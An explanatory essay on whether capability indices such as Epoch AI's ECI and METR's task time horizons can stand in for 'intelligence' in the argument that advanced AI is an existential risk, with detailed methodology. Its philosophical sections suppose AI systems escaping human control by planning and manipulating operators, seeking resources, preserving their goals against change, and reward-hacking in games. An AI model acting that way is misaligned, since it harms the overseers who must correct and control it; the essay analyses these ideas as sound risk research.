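# Capability indices and task time horizons as single measures of AI capability in risk arguments

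## The ambiguity of "intelligence" in arguments for AI risk

A capability index and a task time horizon each express an AI model's ability as a single number. An index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many tests. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known time horizons. Forecasters use both numbers to describe how fast AI is improving. The numbers are also relevant to an older argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Critics say this argument uses the word "intelligence" in two different senses, and a measured number might replace the word.

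Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass humans and take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect this. A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops this argument at length. Most objections have appeared in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds few scholarly papers that develop a case against the argument and names only one, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

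### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- Singularity claim: people may well come to build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: an agent can have any goals whatever, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

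The argument requires both premises. Without the orthogonality thesis, one could hope that a superintelligence would be too wise or decent to harm anybody, and without the singularity claim, the owners of an AI with terrible goals might simply be able to switch it off. Bostrom's wording of the orthogonality thesis is a little weaker, saying that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

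Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if one reads each of them charitably. Their complaint is that the charitable readings differ. For the singularity claim they go to Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is human intelligence with more of everything, and they call it general intelligence. For the orthogonality thesis they go to a different passage of Bostrom's, where "intelligence" means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning: skill at finding the means to an end, whatever the end may be. They call this instrumental intelligence, and they trace it to decision theory. There an agent has a utility function *u*, which assigns a value to each outcome *o*, and it picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

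EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

A more intelligent agent in this sense estimates the probabilities better and searches more possible actions. The function *u* is an input to the calculation, and getting better at the calculation doesn't change it. So this kind of intelligence can go with any goal.

The argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, general and instrumental, so its conclusion does not follow even if every premise is true. Philosophers call this fault equivocation. "Feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" has the same fault. Müller and Cannon argue that treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence does not solve the problem, because orthogonality would then hold only for that part, while the agent that escapes human control has general intelligence as a whole.

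They consider whether one sense of "intelligence" could work in both premises, trying each in turn. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could decide that this is a poor way to spend a life, and stop. An agent that exceeds humans in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

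If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the singularity claim. AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go far better than any person, already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess computer that does become dangerous, because it works out that it would win more games with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no human interference. But Müller and Cannon point out that to get there, the machine has to step outside the frame of chess and consider what else in the world is relevant. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could do this but could not consider whether winning at chess matters.

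They accept that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe in general. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake.

### Häggström's reply

Two months after the paper appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström circulated a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), in which he argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and until someone identifies one, he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as something different.

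Häggström grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and sometimes would, but he denies that it would often revise them. Take the stock example of an AI whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and suppose that it considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It needs some criterion for which goal is better. Because its goal is still to maximise paperclips, it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and would nearly always keep its current goal. He allows for odd exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did, the first AI would change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

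He deals with the arbitrary line in a similar way. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that seem open to a superintelligent Go program (I cannot win if I am turned off) and thoughts that seem closed to it (killing all humans has negative utility). Häggström answers that the program can entertain all of these thoughts but does not *accept* the ones about ethics. Its utility is the number of Go games it wins, so "negative utility" means fewer wins, and in that sense the claim about killing all humans is false. Greater intelligence does not make an agent more likely to believe false claims, so it would not lead the program to accept this one.

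Häggström acknowledges that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves a gap in this reply. If such truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them, then his paperclip maximiser would give up making paperclips and the argument would fail. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives them some probability, which lowers the risk in the conclusion without removing it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung criticises the third condition more strongly. Philosophers who tie moral judgement to motivation are making a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. On their view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone has not sincerely judged that killing is wrong, but that does not make the machine any less dangerous.

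*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a 2026 paper, opposes the orthogonality thesis, arguing that intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This seems right about organisms, but it is less clear that it applies to AI, where engineers choose what to reward. Dung notes that one can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including silly ones. For example, programs that learn video games sometimes find an exploit and go round in circles collecting points. But Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward function could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which is the ability that matters for the argument about catastrophe.

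Müller and Cannon charge the argument for AI risk with equivocating between general and instrumental intelligence. Häggström's reply is stronger, so long as his three conditions on morality do not all hold. The argument can use "intelligence" throughout to mean "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that Müller and Cannon themselves quote from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. But this definition does not settle how to compare amounts of intelligence. In a footnote, Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional and takes "more intelligent" to mean higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. By that rule, many pairs of agents cannot be ranked. For example, a system that is better than a person at programming and worse at persuasion is neither more nor less intelligent than that person. Anyone who argues from the premise that AI will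 be "more intelligent than humans" therefore has to specify which abilities they mean, and these can change from one premise to the next.

### Two claims inside the singularity claim

The change is easiest to see in the singularity claim, which combines two claims. The growth premise is that AI will become far more capable than humans, in part by improving itself. The danger premise is that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues also separate the two when they lay out the standard reasoning, in which rapid self-improvement is one step and the loss of control comes later, through abilities such as strategic planning and persuasion.

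Either premise could be true without the other. Dung remarks that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in a few strategically important domains. Conversely, AI systems could keep improving at designing chips and training algorithms until they were far beyond any human engineer, yet remain very bad at deceiving the people who run them.

The two premises also rest on different abilities. Good's intelligence explosion depends on skill at designing machines. Escape from human control depends on planning, finding weaknesses in computer systems and manipulating people, and no doubt on resources and luck as well. Because "intelligence" covers all these abilities, an argument can mistakenly treat evidence about one as evidence about another. This ambiguity is separate from the one about goals that Müller and Cannon found, and Häggström's reply does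 not address it.

It helps to replace the word "intelligence" in the argument with *M*, which stands for some quantity that AI systems have more or less of.

1. Growth: AI systems will reach a level of *M* of at least *g*, far above the human level.
2. Danger: a system with *M* of at least *d* could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.
3. Orthogonality: more or less any level of *M* can go with more or less any final goal.

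If *M* is the same in all three lines and *g* is at least as large as *d*, then there will be systems that could escape control and whose goals might be more or less anything. This is enough for the conclusion, which claims only that there is a risk. Müller and Cannon's version concludes that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control, which is more than the argument needs. The condition that *g* is at least *d* is easy to overlook when the premises are in words, because "far more capable than humans" seems to imply "sufficiently capable", though nothing guarantees that it does.

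David Chalmers has shown how to state the growth argument without the word "intelligence", in terms of any capacity that can increase itself. Capability indices and time horizons suggest a more concrete remedy, which is to let *M* be the ECI score or the time horizon. The question "How much of it does this system have?" then has an answer that one can look up. Equivocation becomes much harder, since nobody can quietly change what a published score is.

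A precise definition can miss what a term was meant to capture, a problem psychologists know well. A theorist could define hunger as the number of hours since an animal last ate, but a psychologist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues would reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Similarly, the sentence "a system with a sufficiently high ECI score could escape human control" is unambiguous, but philosophers' arguments for the danger premise are about planning and manipulation, not ECI scores. Those arguments support the sentence only if the score measures these abilities.

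### What it takes to measure an ability

Both numbers are calculated from the performance of AI models on sets of tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. It might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems, scored by the number of correct answers. People can observe a model's score, but they have to infer its mathematical ability from scores, so statisticians call that ability a latent variable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capabilities with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly.

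Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the classic account by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, uses the example of a hypothetical test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. It is not enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims,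 which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation establishes that X measures proneness to anxiety. The evidence is the whole pattern, in which X has the correlations that a theory of anxiety predicts and lacks those it does not predict.

A measure can turn out to be better than the standard it was first checked against, as temperature did in Cronbach and Meehl's example. At first, a column of mercury was of interest only because it rose when things felt hotter. Then people found that observers agreed on the readings, that samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading every time, and that a theory of moving particles explained why. The human sense of heat, originally the standard, became peripheral. An AI capability score would need roughly this kind of support to replace "intelligence".

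Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a test score, not to the test itself. The same ECI score might be good evidence that a model will do well on the next mathematics benchmark and poor evidence that it could evade its operators. Messick also describes two ways an interpretation can fail. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the ability, as a coding test would if someone read it as a test of general competence. Or it may measure something extraneous, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know. An AI model that saw the test questions during training has the same unearned advantage.

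Builders of AI benchmarks have often skipped this work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarizes the review as finding that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept being measured, or none, and that slightly under half had no reported validation, not even a rationale. An index inherits the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, although errors specific to one benchmark may partly cancel out across many.

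### Four requirements

For a measured quantity to take the place of "intelligence" in the argument, it has to meet four requirements.

1. **It means the same in every premise.** If the evidence for growth is a rise in exam scores, then the danger premise has to be about exam scores too, and not about skill at deceiving people.
2. **It applies to humans and machines alike.** A stopwatch can time both a runner and a car, but a test that only AI models have taken cannot show that a model is far more capable than humans.
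3. **Its units support claims about speed.** A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, whereas the gap between first and second place in a race may be an inch or a mile.
4. **It tracks the ability that each premise is about.** Good's explosion concerns the design of machines, so a score that goes up because models know more history is no evidence for it.

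People and AI models are hard to compare by score because they can reach the same score in very different ways. For Messick, only evidence can settle whether a score means the same thing for different groups of test-takers. Units also matter, because an "explosion" is a claim about rates. If a score only ranks models in the right order, its logarithm or its square ranks them equally well (for positive scores), and the same series of models can seem to speed up on one version and slow down on another. It makes sense to say that progress was faster this year than last only if the score is on an interval scale, where equal differences in score mean equal differences in what is being measured.

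A single measure of capability has to keep the same meaning throughout the argument and also track the ability that each premise is about. These requirements are in tension because the growth premise is about skill at AI research and the danger premise is about skill at getting round human control. One number can meet both requirements only if the two skills rise and fall together, or if some common ability drives them both. Some evidence points that way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. This may mean that one underlying ability affects performance on very different tests. It may also mean that many tests labelled "safety" mostly measure general capability, in which case the abilities that matter most for the danger premise could be among those that nobody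 has yet measured separately.

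## How benchmark scores are combined into one index

The ECI assumes that one common ability lies behind a model's scores on very different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do. They use one anyway because methods of this kind were largely untested, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would give informative results. Epoch AI's empirical reason for using one number is that models near the top of one benchmark's ranking tend to be near the top of the others. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73.

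The method makes it possible to compare models from different years, which may have no informative test in common. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that require common sense, is now so easy that OpenAI's o1 and its stronger successor o3 would both get nearly full marks. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, cannot distinguish old models, since GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0%.

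### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, the number that becomes its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) = 0.5, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

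The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the same rise takes about 13.

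A hypothetical benchmark might have a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.4. Ho and colleagues put the original GPT-4 at a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

- GPT-4: 3 × (1.60 − 2.40) = −2.4, and σ(−2.4) ≈ 0.08, so the predicted score is about 8%.
- GPT-5: 3 × (2.65 − 2.40) = 0.75, and σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68, so the predicted score is about 68%.

The same gap in capability can produce a large or small gap in scores on this benchmark. Claude 2.0, at 1.40, would score about 5%, only three or four percentage points behind GPT-4, which is 0.20 units more capable. o3, at 2.51, would score about 58%, ten points behind GPT-5, which is only 0.14 units more capable. The benchmark separates models well only when their capability is close to 2.4.

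### Fitting the formula to scores

Calculating a model's capability from its scores with the formula requires the slope and difficulty of each benchmark. These are not known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated all three together. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled only about a fifth of the 6,802 cells in the table, even after they dropped every model with three scores or fewer. They used these scores to estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

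The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, which is ordinary least squares. Ho and colleagues add regularisation, a small penalty on large parameter values, so that one odd score cannot push a model with few results to an extreme. The calculation takes a few seconds.

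Old and new models can be placed on one scale because some models took tests from both periods. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of the index, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Neither has a score on the other's test, but five other models have scores on both. These five link the tests only weakly, because they all scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Those scores are towards the flat ends of both curves, where a large change in capability hardly changes the score. Most of the information about how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K therefore has to come from other benchmarks.

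Flat curves also distort the difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks. When no model does well on a new test, the data cover only the bottom of its curve, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the test's difficulty.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. In the example above, a capability of 12.65 against a difficulty of 12.4 also gives 68%. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction either, so 1.5 × (5.3 − 4.8) is still 0.75. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

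Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index, the ECI, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues score these models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of their units is worth about 24 ECI points. This conversion puts GPT-4 at about 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early data. A model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130, because the value of 130 was an arbitrary choice.

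### The index today

The index has grown since 2025. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on AI developers' reports for 14. One of the 32 is METR's time horizon, so the ECI and the time horizon are not fully independent.

Before the fit, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing and faulty questions. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a score of about 25%, so 25% becomes the new zero. If a benchmark contains faulty questions, the highest possible score becomes the new 100%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, which left 57% as the maximum, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers would count as about 70%. Many models also have several scores on the same benchmark because people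 ran them at different settings, such as more or less time to "think". Epoch AI keeps the highest because it wants to know the most that a model can do.

A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its corrected scores fall between 10% and 90%. Previously any four scores were enough. The new rule excludes models whose results all lie on the flat ends of the curves.

Epoch AI has also replaced least squares with Bayesian estimation. The new method starts from a very wide range of possible values for each capability and difficulty and weights them by how well they account for the scores. The ECI is the average of the resulting distribution and is published with a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the model's assumptions hold. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Claude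 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are set by definition.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The expected scatter around a predicted score μ is 2n√(μ(1 − μ)), where n is the benchmark's noise level. For a noise level of 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. A benchmark whose scores scatter widely has less influence on the estimates than one whose scores stay close to the curve, without anyone setting the weights by hand.

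### Single questions and averages

Epoch AI took its formula from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. In educational testing, the formula usually gives the probability that a student with a certain ability will answer a single question correctly, based on that question's difficulty and slope, which testers call its discrimination. The ECI applies the same formula to a model's average score on a whole benchmark.

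Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain how much this choice can matter. Nearly all AI benchmarks report a plain average, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory can give two models with the same average different ability estimates. Suppose a test has ten questions that strong models nearly always get right and weak ones nearly always get wrong, and ten badly worded questions that strong and weak models answer about equally well. If one model gets only the first ten right and another gets only the badly worded ten right, both score 50%, but item response theory rates the first model higher.

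Ho and colleagues use averages because nobody has published question-by-question results for many benchmarks, and they preferred a wide range of benchmarks to finer data on a few. One drawback they name is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit, because it then supplies two scores per model, even though the questions and answers are the same. The number of questions in a benchmark doesn't affect its weight. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, provides one score per model, as does a test with a few dozen.

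In the current list, for example, the hardest tier of FrontierMath has a separate entry from the three easier ones, and ARC-AGI has one entry for each of two versions. The differences in difficulty may justify separate entries, but the influence of mathematics or visual puzzles on the ECI still depends partly on how publishers happened to divide their benchmarks.

Item-level data would still leave a problem, because item response theory treats mistakes as random slips. Jo and Wilson argue that this is reasonable for people but wrong for current AI systems, whose answers shift systematically with a question's phrasing or format. If a benchmark's wording happens to suit one family of models, adding more questions with the same wording will not cancel out the advantage.

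### Weights that people choose

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average, with weights chosen by the company. In version 4.3, from September 2026, tests of agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) make up 30% of the index, coding 20%, general abilities 30% and scientific reasoning 20%. The Artificial Analysis announcement lists the weight of each test. The heaviest, at 15%, is AA-Briefcase, in which models work on simulated office projects that would take weeks.

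A weighted average falls when harder tests replace easier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the index and 53 on another about a week later, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell further.

| Version | Main changes to the tests | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | (starting point) | 61 | 66 |
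| 4.2 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA Diamond removed | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | Harder Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaced a banking test | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it released version 4.2 that the best models had saturated GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A saturated test adds nearly its full weight to every leading model's score. GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, adds much less. Astra had the best result on it, 33.2%, which at a weight of 10% adds 3.3 points out of a possible 10.

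The changes also removed Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra, although neither model had changed. Astra was seven percentage points ahead on both GDP.pdf and the new Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of these leads is worth 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 was better at AA-Briefcase and at scientific programming. With the two models tied at 53, which one is "more intelligent" depends on the weights. Moving a few per cent of the weight from office projects to the command line would put Astra first, and the reverse would put Fable 5.1 first.

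Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared either. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, but 50 on version 4.3. By November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Comparing that score with the June one would make it look as if there had been no progress in five months.

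The ECI handles new tests better. When a hard benchmark is added and every model scores badly on it, the fit assigns the benchmark a high difficulty, and the models' capability estimates need not fall. The estimates still change a little, because Epoch AI refits everything whenever it adds data. o3 had an ECI of about 144 in the early data and has 147 in a later table, although Epoch AI also changed its method in between.

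Hand-set weights have advantages too. Anyone can check why a model's score rose, and Artificial Analysis can give more weight to the tests it considers most realistic. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes indexes for professions such as law and finance, which weight each ability by how often work in that field requires it. The general index has no such standard for its weights, and neither does the ECI, whose weights depend on which benchmarks exist and how many models have taken them. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

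### A third scale, built to measure prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an economic study, provides a check on how much such choices matter. It builds a capability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for improvements in model quality.

The formula is a close relative of Epoch AI's:

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

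Here θ is the model's capability, and d and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which undoes the S-shaped curve. Zhu fixes the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Ho and colleagues measure errors in percentage points, so the difference between 98% and 99% hardly matters to their fit. Zhu measures errors after the logit transformation, which makes the step from 98% to 99% as large as the step from 50% to 67%. Scores near 0% or 100% therefore have much more influence on Zhu's fit.

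Zhu also fits the scale in two stages. The first uses only ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024, at least ten from after, and enough variation among the newer models' scores to distinguish them. Zhu then holds the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. Sparse data on new benchmarks therefore cannot distort the link between older and newer models, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

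The anchors do seem to have faults. For nine of the ten, Zhu could test whether models from different years did better or worse than their overall capability predicts. Six failed, in a way that would fit test questions having leaked into some models' training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but affected the distances between models more. When Zhu treated each capability estimate as exact, the fall in quality-adjusted prices went from about 59% a year to about 32% a year. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, the change was smaller and could have been zero.

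These results are about Zhu's scale and do not show that the ECI has the same distortion. But the ECI also relies on old benchmarks to connect old models with new ones, so leaked questions would affect it in a similar way. That would matter for the growth premise, which depends on the distances between models as well as their ranking.

### Selected scores, tuned models and specialists

AI developers choose which results to publish, and they have an incentive to leave out bad ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the index. Its main safeguard is to run some benchmarks itself and collect others from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. In its own tests, Epoch AI uses the same documented settings for every model.

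This protects recent models better than old ones. Epoch AI relies on developers for scores on 14 benchmarks, nearly all of them old tests such as WinoGrande, GSM8K and MMLU. Zhu, who also used Epoch AI's database, found that developers had supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchor benchmarks and 19% of the scores on the rest. So if developers have picked their best results, the effect on the order of today's leading models is probably small, but the effect on the estimated gap between them and the models of 2023 could be larger.

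Keeping a model's highest score creates a bias, because a model run at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than a model run once. This probably favours well-known models, which get tested more often.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and its ECI will then overstate its capability. There is some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. The true gap between these and proprietary models may therefore be wider than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI lists tuning as a limitation that the ECI inherits from its benchmarks. Artificial Analysis guards against tuning more directly by keeping the questions or answers to some tests secret. These tests made up 20% of the weight in version 4.1 of its index and 45% in version 4.3.

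Specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very good in their own field. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, even if its own general ECI is 155. The mathematics and software indexes use subsets of the general benchmarks, but the cybersecurity index includes many tests that are not in the general index, so a system can have a cybersecurity score and no general ECI.

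## How a task-completion time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The ECI instead infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of AI models, so an ECI of 150 can't be translated into human terms. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, and a task that takes them four hours counts as harder than one that takes four minutes. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and calculates the horizon from the model's successes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to express what AI systems can do in terms of what humans can do.

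A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. Many people misread the horizon as the length of time an AI can work alone, but the model might finish one of those tasks in twenty minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a working program in one go. A model that runs for ten hours on a job that takes a person thirty minutes has not shown a horizon of more than thirty minutes.

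### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. They wrote 66 themselves, called software atomic actions (SWAA), which take a person 1 to 30 seconds each. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which all count as eight-hour tasks.

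| Time for a person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster by moving the work to a graphics chip |

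The suite needs very short tasks to estimate a horizon for old models, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute.

Each task must be self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program. It must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

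METR mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage within a year or two. One of the paper's main authors acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that this could bias the selection of tasks, even though METR tries to make them equally fair to people and models.

### Timing people

Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity set the human baseline for the HCAST tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They got the same instructions as the AI systems and worked in the same computing environment. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than the others. METR staff did the SWAA tasks, using a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they answered.

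A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. For two people who took one hour and four hours, this is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Failed attempts and attempts that broke the rules, for example by using AI tools, don't count. Of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286. For 21 tasks they had no usable successful attempt, so they estimated the length from test runs under looser conditions and from similar tasks.

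RE-Bench works differently because its problems are open-ended. People had about eight hours to get the best result they could, and the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark for AI models.

### Running the model

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task in the main set. Each attempt has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

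This comes to about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. But METR says an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Each run counts as either a success or a failure, so on RE-Bench a model that gets most of the way to the pass mark scores the same as one that achieves nothing. GPT-2 could not use the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assumed it would score zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This is a safe assumption, since the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero on all of them.

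### From success rates to a horizon

The last step fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

This is the ECI formula with two changes. The difficulty, log *t*, is set by measured human completion time, not estimated in the fit, and the slope varies by model instead of by benchmark. METR can therefore fit each model separately, so a new model's results do not change an old model's horizon, although they can change an old model's ECI score.

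Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success (the logit of *p*) fall by 0.6 each time the length of the task doubles. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Task length | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

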